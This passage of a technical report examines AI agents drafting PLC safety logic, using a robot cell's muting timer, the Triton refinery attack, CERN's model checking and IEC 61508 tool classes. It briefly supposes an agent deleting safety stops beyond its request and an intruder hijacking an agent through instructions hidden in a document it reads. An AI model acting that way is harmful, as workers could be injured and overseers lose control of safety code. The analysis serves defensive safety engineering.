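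During acceptance, the result depends on which tests people carry out:

| Test | Accepted program | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| A pallet passes within the time limit | Robot keeps running | Robot keeps running |
| Someone breaks the beams with no pallet in the gap | Robot stops | Robot stops |
| A pallet stays in the gap | Robot stops when the limit expires | Robot keeps running |

Only the last test reveals the mistake. It takes a few seconds, but the tester has to know that muting should have a time limit. Someone who derives the tests from the new code will find no timer and have no reason to leave a pallet standing. The test has to come from the specification, which should give a maximum muting time. If the specification only requires muting "while a pallet passes", the draft arguably meets it.

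A comparison with the archived project would also show the deleted timer. The reviewer would then have to recognize that the timer protected people, even though the agent may have called it redundant in a comment.

### No published trials found

A limited search found no published trial in which a language model wrote or changed fail-safe blocks, applications based on PLCopen's safety specification, or the shutdown functions of a process plant. Such trials may exist, for example in manufacturers' internal reports. The muting example therefore shows how a mistake could get through, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

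A useful trial would assign the same changes to engineers with and without an agent, and count the dangerous mistakes left after review. The trial would have to be large. If none of n independent changes contains a dangerous mistake, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Thirty changes without a dangerous mistake would therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, and it would take about 3,000 to rule out rates above one in 1,000.

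A factory's own experience is weaker evidence than a trial because the staff may not notice the mistakes. The robot cell could run for years without its muting limit before a pallet jams and someone walks in beside it.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders used an engineering computer to tamper with safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricons, which shut down a process that becomes dangerous. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the Tricon as a safety PLC.

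Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) gives this timeline, compiled from public reports:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May | Intruders enter the company's office network |
| Around 23 May | First signs that they have reached an engineering workstation of the safety system |
| 2 June | One safety controller trips and the refinery stops for a week |
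| 4 August | Six controllers trip and the refinery stops for ten days |

CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) cites FireEye, a security firm that investigated the attack, as saying that the attacker used remote access to the workstation to reprogram the controllers. More precisely, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the malware added its own code to the firmware, the built-in software that runs the safety program. This changed the controllers at a lower level than an ordinary edit to the safety program would.

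The controllers' key switches should have prevented the attack. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, notes that the malware could work only with the key in the "PROGRAM" position. At a press briefing that Automation World covered, Schneider Electric said someone had left the key there while the system was operating. The company had an interest in pointing to a customer's mistake, but E&E News, drawing on interviews and unpublished documents, also reports that the intruders could overwrite only devices left in program mode.

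The refinery attacked with Triton in 2017 had no patch to install, because the manufacturer did not know about the vulnerability before the attack and released a corrected version in June 2018. The refinery could, however, have turned the controller's key switch out of program mode. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless uses Triton as an example of what can happen when companies leave vulnerabilities unpatched.

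A US indictment described in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators wanted the safety system to work unsafely while appearing normal. According to the FBI, the plant stopped because the malware had bugs. In August, a check between redundant processors found that their application code failed validation, and the controllers shut the plant down.

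Schneider Electric presented this as proof that the system had done its job. It had, but the outcome also depended on the intruders' mistake. A check between processors can detect a program that arrived damaged or that differs between processors. The muting draft would be loaded onto the controller in the normal way, so every processor would have the same complete program and the check would detect nothing wrong.

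The first shutdown could have exposed the attack two months earlier. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests at the plant and took the controller to their laboratory, but they found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the specialists blamed a mechanical failure. The plant restarted while the intruders still had access.

### What carries over to an AI agent

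An agent works on the computer from which engineers load the safety program, so it can use the same route as the Triton intruders. The FBI recommends connecting such workstations only to the safety network. A workstation connected this way cannot run an agent that depends on a language model in the cloud. A company could instead run a model on a local computer, or let the agent work on a copy of the project elsewhere and scan the files before bringing them back.

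This advice is harder to follow for the robot cell because it assumes that the safety system has its own network and workstation, as in a refinery. With a combined controller, engineers edit both programs in the same software, often on a computer that also needs access to the rest of the factory. The company then has to rely more on passwords, user rights and the key switch, if there is one.

A key switch works equally well against intruders and agents. The FBI recommends procedures for the key's position, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm is especially useful with an agent because it alerts operators that code can be loaded, before anything has gone wrong.

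The June shutdown suggests another precaution. If a safety controller stops for no clear reason after an agent has worked on the project, engineers should compare the program in the controller with the accepted version before they restart the machine. This comparison might not have exposed Triton, because a signature over the safety program may not cover firmware changes, but it should reveal an agent's edit to the safety program.

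Triton also shows the risk of letting an agent edit both the safety and standard programs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes ICS-CERT's assessment that a degraded safety system does not make a correctly working process malfunction, but that the damage could be severe if malware also attacks the process. An attacker has to break into both systems to cause that damage, whereas an agent with access to both programs could weaken both through one misunderstanding.

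Suppose the standard program in the robot cell pauses the robot when the conveyor jams. An agent asked to prevent unnecessary stops could remove both this pause and the time limit in the muting logic. Either change alone would leave one stop in place, but together they would leave the robot running beside a worker who is clearing the jam. Using a separate agent for each program would reduce this risk, but two copies of the same model might misread the request in the same way.

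### What does not carry over

The Triton attackers meant to do harm or prepare for it, and they hid their work. After the August shutdown, they deleted traces of their tools from the engineering workstations, according to E&E News. An agent that makes a mistake in an assigned task normally has no reason to hide it, so change histories and comparisons between projects should be much more useful than they were at the refinery.

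The intruders needed stolen administrator passwords and a previously unknown vulnerability, and they took about three months to reach the August shutdown. An engineer may give an agent the same access in a few minutes by giving it a login. Defenses that look for intruders will not raise an alarm, since the agent's access is authorized.

An agent's mistakes can also be harder to notice than the bugs in Triton, which caused shutdowns that eventually led people to investigate. An agent's edit goes through the compiler and reaches the controller as a normal program. Someone will complain and look into it if the edit makes the machine stop too often, but if it removes a necessary stop, production may run more smoothly than before.

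One deliberate attack does not show how often an agent would make a dangerous change. Attackers also remain a risk for companies that use agents. An intruder who takes over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, gains whatever access the agent has. If that includes loading the safety program, the intruder no longer needs to steal an engineer's password.

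## Can checking make AI-drafted safety logic trustworthy?

Checking can show that an AI-drafted safety program meets every listed requirement, but not that the list is complete. For a function as small as monitoring the robot cell's guard door, software can check every state the program can reach. Someone other than the model that drafted the code still has to decide what should happen in each state.

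### Does it matter who wrote the code?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote a safety program, because reviewers judge it by whether it agrees with the specification and passes its tests. People write faulty safety programs too. When engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked the safety program of a magnet test facility, they found mistakes in both the program and its specification.

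Safety logic is also easier to check thoroughly than most software because it is short and built largely from certified blocks. A draft may consist mainly of connections and settings, which a reviewer can compare with the specification one by one. On this view, a factory that trusts its checks on an engineer's draft should also trust them on an AI draft.

The opposing view is that no factory's checks are complete, and that they are suited to catching the mistakes people make. For example, an engineer may copy a block for a second door and forget to change one variable, and an experienced reviewer knows to look for that. A language model's draft usually has consistent names and confident comments whether or not the logic is right, so the reviewer has fewer clues to where the errors are. After thirty good drafts, she may also read the next one less carefully. Psychologists call this tendency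 to rely too much on a machine's suggestions automation bias.

Above all, tests cannot catch a missing requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a maximum muting time. An engineer who has seen pallets jam might add the limit without being asked.

The two views differ least on precisely stated requirements. For these, model checking can replace much of the reviewer's judgment with a complete search.

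### Model checking the guard door

Suppose an AI agent drafts this logic for the guard door (in Structured Text for readability, and without the other safety functions):

```
IF S_Reset THEN
    S_RobotEnable := TRUE;
ELSIF NOT S_DoorClosed THEN
    S_RobotEnable := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

A tester opens the door, and the robot stops. She closes it and presses reset, and the robot gets power again. Both results are correct. A model checker examines the program in four steps:

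1. It translates the code into a state model. Here the state is the stored value of `S_RobotEnable`, and each scan leads to a new state that depends on the two inputs.
2. It takes a property from the engineer, stated as a formula.
3. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible combination of inputs until it finds no new states.
4. If the property is false anywhere, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation.

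In words, the property for the guard door is: "At the end of every scan, if the door is open, the robot has no power." In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, it looks like this:

```
AG ((EndOfScan AND NOT S_DoorClosed) -> NOT S_RobotEnable)
```

`A` means "for every possible sequence of inputs", `G` means "at every moment", and the arrow means "implies". The formula refers to the end of the scan because a variable can briefly have another value during the scan, and only the final value reaches the outputs.

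With two possible stored values and four combinations of inputs, there are eight cases:

| Door | Reset button | `S_RobotEnable` after the scan | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Not pressed | Unchanged | Holds |
| Closed | Pressed | TRUE | Holds |
| Open | Not pressed | FALSE | Holds |
| Open | Pressed | TRUE | Violated |

The counterexample is a single scan with the door open and the reset button pressed. The draft checks the reset first, so pressing the button powers the robot even if a technician is inside the fence. If the engineer puts the door condition first, the checker finds no violation.

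The corrected program still has a fault. If someone tapes down the reset button, the robot gets power as soon as the door closes. The property covers only an open door, so the program passes the check. The engineer has to think of this case and add a property that requires someone to press the button again after the door closes.

A program that never powers the robot would also pass, because it never powers the robot with the door open. The engineer therefore needs a property such as `EF (EndOfScan AND S_RobotEnable)`, which requires that at least one sequence of inputs eventually lets the robot run.

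### What CERN found

A real safety program has too many cases to list in a table. A program with 240 Boolean inputs has about 1.8 × 10⁷² combinations of inputs in a single scan. Model checkers can handle many states at once by describing them with one formula. In a thesis on checking PLC programs, Darvas developed reductions that simplify the model without changing the result of the check.

CERN's tool PLCverif hides most of the mathematics from the engineer. The engineer fills in a sentence pattern, and the tool turns it into temporal logic, translates the PLC code, runs a model checker and presents a readable result (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017). *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a pattern for a lamp with two buttons: if, at the end of a cycle, the first button is pressed and the second is not, the lamp must be on.

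The method worked on a complete fail-safe program at the magnet test facility, SM18. According to a presentation from CERN, the program had 240 Boolean inputs and about 2,000 lines when exported as text. Engineers formalized about 30 verification cases, and each property took one to two minutes to check on average. If each case has one property, the whole set takes at most about an hour, so they could repeat it after every change. The presentation doesn't report how many mistakes were found or whether the program had already passed acceptance, so it doesn't show how many ordinary testing would have missed.

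Some requirements are easier to verify by model checking than by testing. A 2014 CERN presentation gives the example "if out1 is true, out2 should be false". A tester can try many inputs without finding a violation, but cannot try them all. *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, IMAR's announcement of a 2025 talk, describes model checking as a key approach for CERN's critical PLC programs, used alongside testing.

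The method has limits even when the properties are right:

- A checker that has no model of the machine usually lets every input change at any time. This is useful for a property such as the one for the guard door, because the search then includes everything the real door can do. But the checker may also report violations that could never happen on the machine.
- Some programs are still too large or complex to search completely.
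- Certified blocks often hide their code. As *Formal Verification as a Service* (2025) points out, engineers have to know exactly how such blocks behave before they can verify a program that contains them. A muting block therefore makes the safety program shorter to review, but may make it harder to verify.
- A model checker cannot detect that an electrician has connected the wrong door switch or that the robot takes too long to brake.

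### Generating safety code without a language model

Engineers can also avoid the question of whether to trust a language model by generating the code with ordinary software. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, presented such a generator for CERN in 2023. Its input is a cause-effect matrix, a table that lists which signals trigger which reactions. For the robot cell, part of the matrix could look like this:

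| Signal | Stop robot | Stop conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| `S_EStopOK` | N | N |
| `S_DoorClosed` | N | |
| `S_CurtainClear` | NA1 | |
| `S_Muting` | NA1 | |

N means that the signal triggers the reaction when it is FALSE, so a cut wire to the door switch stops the robot. Entries with the same number after the A have to apply together, so an interrupted curtain stops the robot only if muting is off. All other entries in a column are alternatives. In Structured Text, the matrix means:

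```
StopRobot := NOT S_EStopOK OR NOT S_DoorClosed
             OR (NOT S_CurtainClear AND NOT S_Muting);
StopConveyor := NOT S_EStopOK;
```

The CERN tool writes the same kind of logic in ladder and saves it as an XML file, which engineers import into TIA Portal and compile as a safety program. The generator follows fixed rules, so the same matrix should always produce the same code. Engineers can test these rules thoroughly once and reuse them, whereas a language model may write a different program each time.

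Germinario and colleagues still did not rely on the generator alone. It is not certified, because they considered certification too long and expensive. Their workflow therefore also derives formal properties and test cases from the matrix. PLCverif checks the code against the properties, and engineers run the tests. For another part of SM18, the generator turned 19 matrices with more than 350 variables into 19 function blocks and their data blocks. In 2023 CERN planned to use this program in a later upgrade. Germinario and colleagues expect less work and fewer coding mistakes, but they give no figures for either.

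These checks can reveal a mistake in the translation but not in the matrix. If an engineer leaves out the N for the guard door, it will also be missing from the code, the properties and the tests. But the mistake is easier to see in a small table than in ladder code, and a maintenance technician who cannot program could also review the table.

Cause-effect matrices also suit only part of the robot cell. Apart from simple delays, their outputs depend only on the current inputs, but the reset logic has to remember that someone opened the door. Germinario and colleagues want to add state machines, which can describe such sequences. Until then, engineers need certified blocks or hand-written logic for functions with memory. Language models made many of their mistakes in CycleBench on such functions.

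A company could combine the two approaches by having a language model draft the matrix from a written specification, an engineer correct it, and the generator write the code. The model could still omit a row, but any mistake it made would be in the matrix the engineer reviews rather than only in the ladder logic.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

A check adds little if it comes from the same misunderstanding as the code, as in the Agents4PLC example, where the program and its properties contained the same misreading of a sensor. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured a related effect with Python programs. Five language models wrote ten solutions for each programming task. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, preferring those whose faults were hard to find. The models then wrote tests, either before seeing any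 code or after seeing the faulty code.

Tests written before the code found about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written afterward. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The rates are low partly because the faults were chosen to be difficult, and PLC code may give different results. But even the tests written first missed about three in four faults, so writing tests first helps but is not a sufficient safeguard.

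This is probably because a model that sees the code treats it as a description of what should happen. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that expected values written by language models tend to match what the program does instead of what it was meant to do. For the guard door, a model that reads the corrected draft might write a test that holds down reset, closes the door and expects the robot to get power, and the program would pass it.

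Using a separate session for the tests helps only in part. Chen and colleagues had each model write its tests in a session that did not contain the code, but they note that both sessions can still misunderstand the specification in the same way. To check whether such tests detect small mistakes, they made 50 single changes to correct programs, such as replacing one logical operator with another. Tests that accepted the correct program rejected the changed one in 99 of 135 cases (73%), so a test set that looks sound could still miss an AND that should be an OR.

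Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC, which combines several checks, using GPT-4o. The checks accepted 75 programs, but six of these (8%) behaved differently from the hidden reference program. They also rejected 42 correct programs. For a safety program, the six wrong acceptances matter more, because wrongly rejecting a program only causes delay.

Language models may be more useful for suggesting what to test than for predicting the result. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had written for seven sets of programming tasks. In each set, about 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output, and the rest were in the input. An AI tool could therefore suggest tests such as leaving a pallet in the gap or holding down the reset button, while an engineer uses the risk assessment to work out what the robot should do in each case.

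For critical software, people go further and separate the organizations. *Formal Verification as a Service* describes a collaboration between CERN and the German research center GSI that used independent teams, following a recommendation in IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants. A factory with a small engineering department can at least have one person write the properties before anyone asks the agent for code.

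### How well do people review?

A brief search found no study of how many mistakes control engineers catch in AI-written PLC code, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from the benchmarks, because people checked those too.

Two PLC engineers reviewed the CycleBench tasks by comparing the written requirements with the reference programs. According to Chen and colleagues, the engineers refined some of the task descriptions and programs and excluded four of the 305 tasks. The study does not report how many mistakes the engineers missed, so their detection rate is unknown. Formal properties are probably harder to review than these descriptions because they are harder to read. An engineer who approves an AI-drafted property without trying to find an incorrect program that satisfies it could easily miss a defect.

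People can also disagree about what is wrong with a program they know is faulty. Chen and colleagues asked a second person with Structured Text experience to classify the main fault in 40 failed programs, and the answers matched the original classification in 33 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether to use a broad category or a more specific one, which is less serious than missing a fault. A reviewer during acceptance has a harder task because she doesn't know whether the program has a fault.

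The central claim of people who distrust AI drafts is that reviewers defer to fluent code, but none of these figures measure whether they do. The claim is plausible, though the effect on PLC reviews could be large or small. It raises doubts about the common safeguard of making an agent ask before it acts. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), for example, describes an agent designed to wait for a person's approval before high-stakes actions on a PLC. This gives the engineer a chance to stop a bad change, but her approval doesn't prove that she understood the change.

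A company can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding known ones to practice drafts. If the reviewers find 90 of 100, their true detection rate for similar mistakes is probably between 83% and 94%. The added mistakes should include omissions, such as a missing time limit, as well as wrong logic gates. The company must always keep the practice drafts away from the real controller.

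### What the Safety Validation Assistant automates

People still have to test the machine after reviewing the code. ABB's *Safety function test* requires a complete function test for a new safety program. After a later change, engineers need to test only what changed, if they have done a proper impact analysis. This exception works well for a one-line edit. If an agent rewrites the whole block to change one value, the analysis takes longer, and a complete test may be simpler.

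Siemens sells a tool for such tests, the Safety Validation Assistant. Siemens' *TIA Portal V20 Technische Folien* (2024) describes three steps:

1. An engineer defines a test case for each safety function, with the operating mode, the input conditions and the expected reaction. She can do this before commissioning.
2. After commissioning, the software guides her through the tests on the machine. It can record signals over time, which helps to check how quickly a drive slows down.
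3. The software creates a report with the results, recordings, firmware versions and safety parameters, and a separate sheet for signatures.

To test the guard door, she might start in automatic mode with the door closed and the robot enabled, then open the door and check that the enable signal turns off. The test covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator, as does the training in Siemens' *Safety Validation Workshop* (2026). The test can therefore reveal a door switch connected to the wrong input, which a model checker would miss.

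The assistant automates the guidance, recording and paperwork. In the steps Siemens describes, a person still decides which situations to test and what should happen in each. Engineers can copy test cases and store them in a library, which saves time on similar machines but copies any gaps in the tests.

The methods therefore find different mistakes:

| Mistake | Model checking | Function test on the machine |
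|---|---|---|
| Reset works while the door is open | Found if someone states the property | Found if the tester presses reset with the door open |
| Door switch connected to the wrong input | Missed | Found |
| Robot brakes too slowly for the curtain's position | Missed | Found if someone measures the stopping time |
| Specification has no muting limit | Missed | Missed |

Only a person who questions the specification is likely to find the last mistake. A company that saves time by letting an agent draft the code could use some of that time for a second risk assessment, involving maintenance staff who know how people behave around the machine.

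### What a convincing trial would measure

A convincing trial would count the dangerous mistakes that reviewers miss. Engineers and AI agents would draft safety programs from the same specifications, and reviewers would accept or reject them without knowing who wrote them. A separate team would then search the accepted programs for mistakes, using model checking, simulation and tests with faulty sensors. It would count mistakes that can injure someone separately from those that only stop the machine.

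Some of the specifications should have a requirement missing, such as the maximum muting time. The trial could show whether engineers notice such gaps more often than AI agents do, and whether reviewers notice them in either group's drafts. It should record how long each review takes and how many drafts the reviewer has already seen that day. A third group of drafts from a generator such as CERN's would show how much of any difference is due to the language model.

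The necessary size depends on how rare the surviving mistakes are. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the drafts are independent:

| Accepted human drafts with a dangerous mistake | Accepted AI drafts with a dangerous mistake | Accepted drafts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |

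One machine builder could gather enough data for the first row over a few years, but manufacturers or inspection bodies would have to pool their data for the others.

The trial should also report the share of mistakes that reviewers caught in each group. If they caught the same share in both but more mistakes survived in the AI drafts, the agents made more mistakes to begin with, and better models might solve the problem. If reviewers caught a smaller share in the AI drafts, a more accurate model would help less than a different way of reviewing, such as having each reviewer write down the expected behavior before seeing the code.

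## What do standards and law require of safety code drafted by an AI tool?

Most requirements for safety code in standards and EU law are the same whether a person or an AI tool drafted it. People still have to specify, review, test and accept the code. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the basic functional safety standard, also sets requirements for development tools that a language model has trouble meeting. The EU's special rules for AI mainly concern machine learning that runs inside a machine, not fixed code that a language model wrote.

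### Three classes of tools

IEC 61508-3 applies to the software in a safety system and to the software used to develop it, according to its European version, CENELEC's *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010). Development tools that cannot influence the system while it runs are called offline support tools. The standard divides them into three classes by how a fault in the tool could affect the executable code. The definitions and most of the examples below come from the 61508 Association (2024), an industry group.

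| Class | What a fault in the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | It cannot affect the executable code | Text editor, requirements tool that generates no code |
| T2 | It can hide a mistake but not create one | Static analysis tool, test coverage tool |
| T3 | It can put a mistake into the executable code | Optimizing compiler |

Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* explains that T2 and T3 tools need documentation of how they behave and how people may use them. A company using one of these tools also has to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For a T3 tool, the company needs evidence that the tool works as documented, either from successful use in similar projects or from validation tests. Without this evidence, it needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause.

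A certificate from an independent body can provide much of this evidence. Danfoss, for example, has one for version 10.0.X of a set of tools that turn graphical symbols into source code and load the program into the hardware. A later version needs its own justification because it could contain new faults.

### Where a language model fits

A brief search found no published ruling by a certifier or standards committee on the class of a language model, although one may exist. The classes below are inferences from the definitions:

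| What the model does | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Explains the accepted muting logic to an engineer | T1 |
| Writes tests for the muting logic | T2 |
| Drafts a muting block that an engineer reviews and copies into the project | T3 |
| Edits and compiles the project through the engineering interface | T3 |
| Changes the safety program's values while the machine runs | Not an offline tool |

T3 is the better fit for the third row because it includes tools that contribute to the executable code indirectly, though someone could dispute this and call the model a T1 tool, like the text editor in which an engineer types code. A text editor only stores logic that a person thought of, while the model supplies the logic itself. If the model leaves out the muting limit and the reviewer doesn't notice, the mistake reaches the controller. Reviewing the draft makes this less likely, but the model remains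 a T3 tool.

Another objection is that a language model is more like a programmer than a tool. A junior programmer isn't classified as a T3 tool. Instead, the company makes sure that she is competent, and someone else checks her work. Pro2Future (2025), an Austrian research center, reports that its AI assistant passed an official functional safety exam with 70% correct answers. But an exam for people is weak evidence of a model's competence, because a model that answers questions about the standard correctly may still misread a sensor. The engineer who accepts the draft also has to take responsibility for it, since the model cannot, so she needs to understand it as well as if she had written it.

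An agent that edits and compiles the project is in the same class as a model that only drafts a block, but it can fail in more ways. It might change a second block, give an input module the wrong address or compile an outdated copy. The company's assessment has to cover each of these failures. An engineer who copies one reviewed block into the project herself avoids most of them.

An agent that can change values in the running safety program is an online tool. IEC 61508-3 treats such a tool as part of the safety system's software. The agent would therefore have to meet the same requirements as the software it changes, which a language model is very unlikely to do.

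AI tools that generate tests, which fall in class T2, also need care. Pro2Future reports that its assistant generated PLC test code with 93% correctness. A wrong test cannot directly put a mistake into the safety program, but an engineer may change correct code to make the test pass. An agent that writes the tests and then repairs the program belongs in T3.

### Evidence for a tool that can write anything

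The first difficulty in qualifying a language model as a T3 tool is documenting what it will do. CERN's generator turns a cause-effect matrix into ladder logic, so engineers can work out from a given matrix what the code should do and check the generated code against that. The supplier of a language model can document its inputs, settings and permitted uses, but not which program it will write when someone asks it to "get rid of unwanted stops".

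Testing can show how often the model makes mistakes, but ruling out a rate of dangerous mistakes above one in 1,000 would require checking roughly 3,000 drafts. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each draft, that would take 750 hours. A new model version could behave differently, and the company would have to justify relying on the old results. The company should at least use a fixed version, so that the provider cannot replace the model between the tests and the project.

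It is more realistic to control the model's mistakes than to prove that it makes very few. The model drafts the block, a second person reviews it, the qualified compiler translates it, and people test the machine against the specification. Model checking adds strong evidence for properties that are stated precisely. The company has to show that its own reviews and tests catch enough mistakes.

Products that combine both kinds of tool are already on sale. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes Neuron Smart Engineer, an environment for safety and standard applications that has AI support and a T3 qualification for use up to SIL 3. A buyer should ask which functions the certificate covers. A certificate for only the editor and compiler would be useful but would not be evidence that the AI suggests correct safety logic.

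### The next edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, long before language models could write PLC code. The third edition is close to completion. The final vote on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, which contains the software requirements, on 1 June 2026.

The new edition may not settle which class a language model belongs to. In the list of changes to Part 1, AI appears in a clarification of the scope, along with human factors and security. The related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and refer to guidance elsewhere. AI-drafted code may be affected more by two other changes to Part 1, which will add more detailed requirements for competence and new requirements for the independence of those who check functional safety. A company that employs fewer programmers because it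 has an agent will still need competent people to check the agent's work.

### Limited and full variability languages

The requirements for application software also depend on the language. The standards distinguish three kinds by how much freedom they give the programmer:

- With a fixed program language, people only set parameters. The speed limits and zones in a robot's safety configuration are similar.
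- With a limited variability language, people combine ready-made functions for a particular kind of application. Ladder and function block diagrams are the usual examples.
- With a full variability language, such as C, people can write almost any program.

Structured Text is harder to classify. It has loops and allows complicated calculations, so without restrictions it is closer to a full variability language, but a manufacturer can restrict it to a small set of operations for safety work.

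Limited variability languages give programmers less freedom, which leaves fewer ways to make a mistake and makes the logic easier to review, so the standards for particular industries have simpler rules for them. According to IAR's *Functional Safety*, the software requirements of IEC 61511-1, for process plants, cover only application software in fixed or limited variability languages. Engineers writing in C have to use IEC 61508-3 instead. ISO 13849-1 also has stricter requirements for application software in a full variability language.

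A team should therefore not choose a language because the model writes it well. Suppose a controller accepts safety logic in both function block diagrams and C, and the model makes fewer mistakes in C. Switching to C might improve the drafts, but the team would have to follow a more demanding development process, and the reviewer would have to look for mistakes that cannot occur in a function block diagram, such as a pointer to the wrong address.

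### What the standards require of application software

Three standards matter most here: ISO 13849-1:2023 and IEC 62061 for machinery, and IEC 61511 for process plants. They differ in detail, but all require a planned sequence from specification to validation. For the muting logic in the robot cell, the main steps would be:

| Requirement | In the robot cell | If a model drafts the code |
|---|---|---|
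| Specification | State the maximum muting time and the reaction when it expires | People approve it before the model writes code |
| Modular design | Put muting in its own block with clear inputs and outputs | Reject a draft that spreads the logic over several blocks |
| Review | Compare the code with the specification | The reviewer is not the person who instructed the model |
| Test | Leave a pallet in the gap until the limit expires | Derive the test from the specification, not from the draft |
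| Change control | Archive the accepted version and analyze the effects of each change | Treat a newly generated block as a change, even if the request was the same |

The last row matters because a model can write a different program each time. If an engineer asks it to regenerate a block to correct a comment, the timer may change too. She should edit the comment by hand or compare the whole new block with the old one.

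Edition 2.2 of IEC 62061 also lists requirements for independence in software verification and validation, as well as separate use cases for software (IEC, 2026). Checking AI-drafted code in a second session of the same model does not replace a check by an independent person.

ISO 13849-1 also requires safety and standard code to be in separate blocks with defined connections, and it forbids combining their signals in a way that weakens a safety signal. The line `S_DoorClosed OR ServiceMode` breaks the second rule. A simple automatic check could flag every such OR in a draft before a person reviews it.

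When software contains both safety and non-safety functions, IEC 61508-3 requires all of it to meet the safety requirements unless the design ensures that failures in the non-safety functions cannot harm the safety functions. IEC 61511 has a similar rule for process plants.

This rule affects how an AI agent is classified. Suppose the robot cell has 300 lines of safety code and 6,000 lines of standard code. If the two are effectively separated, an agent can edit the standard code as an ordinary programming tool, provided that no change affects a safety function. Without separation, all 6,300 lines are safety-related, and the agent becomes a T3 tool even when it only changes the pallet counter.

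### AI in the machine and AI that wrote the code

If a camera with a neural network replaces the light curtain and stops the robot when it recognizes a person, the AI is part of the safety function. It makes a new decision for every image, and nobody can trace that decision in a ladder diagram. If a language model only drafts the muting logic, no AI runs in the controller. The accepted code follows the same rules in every scan, and its signature stays the same until someone changes the code.

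The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 advises against using AI to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 and above. This does not apply to a language model that drafts a program block and has no connection to the running machine.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes the distinction more systematically. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes six usage levels (the examples are for the robot cell):

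| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A camera system stops the robot |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | AI helps diagnose a worn contactor |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model drafts the muting logic |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function without automatic decisions | A model drafts a diagnostic display |
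| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI controls the conveyor and causes more safety stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation | AI counts boxes on an isolated computer |

The report gives an offline support tool as an example of levels B1 and B2, which supports treating a language model as a tool. Its example for level C is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. That example concerns AI that is running, but badly written conveyor code can have the same effect, so an agent's work on the standard program does not automatically belong in the harmless category.

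The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. The class doesn't matter at level D, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. The class does matter at level B1, so a strict reader could conclude that nobody should use a Class III language model to draft safety logic.

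A good objection to this conclusion is that the report allows people to extract what a machine-learning system has found, analyze and verify it, and then apply existing safety standards to the result. The same should work for ladder code, because an engineer can inspect each line even though she cannot inspect why the model wrote it. The objection is weaker if the draft is too long or complicated for her to check fully.

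TR 5469 provides information rather than binding requirements, so a company cannot use it to prove that its code is acceptable. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the series' scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

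### What changes under the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The text first gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Three groups of provisions matter for AI tools.

The first is protection against corruption, in section 1.1.9 of Annex III. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also identify and protect the software and data that the machine needs to comply with the law. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), this protection must cover accidental and intentional corruption.

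An engineering computer with an AI agent is one of the devices that might connect to the robot cell. Access levels and a key switch help keep it from loading a dangerous change. A manufacturer that relied on a CRC signature alone would have trouble arguing that it had dealt with intentional corruption, because computing a matching signature requires no secret.

The second group concerns records. Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine is placed on the market or put into service. The log must be available for five years after each upload so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. This applies whether a person or a model wrote the new version.

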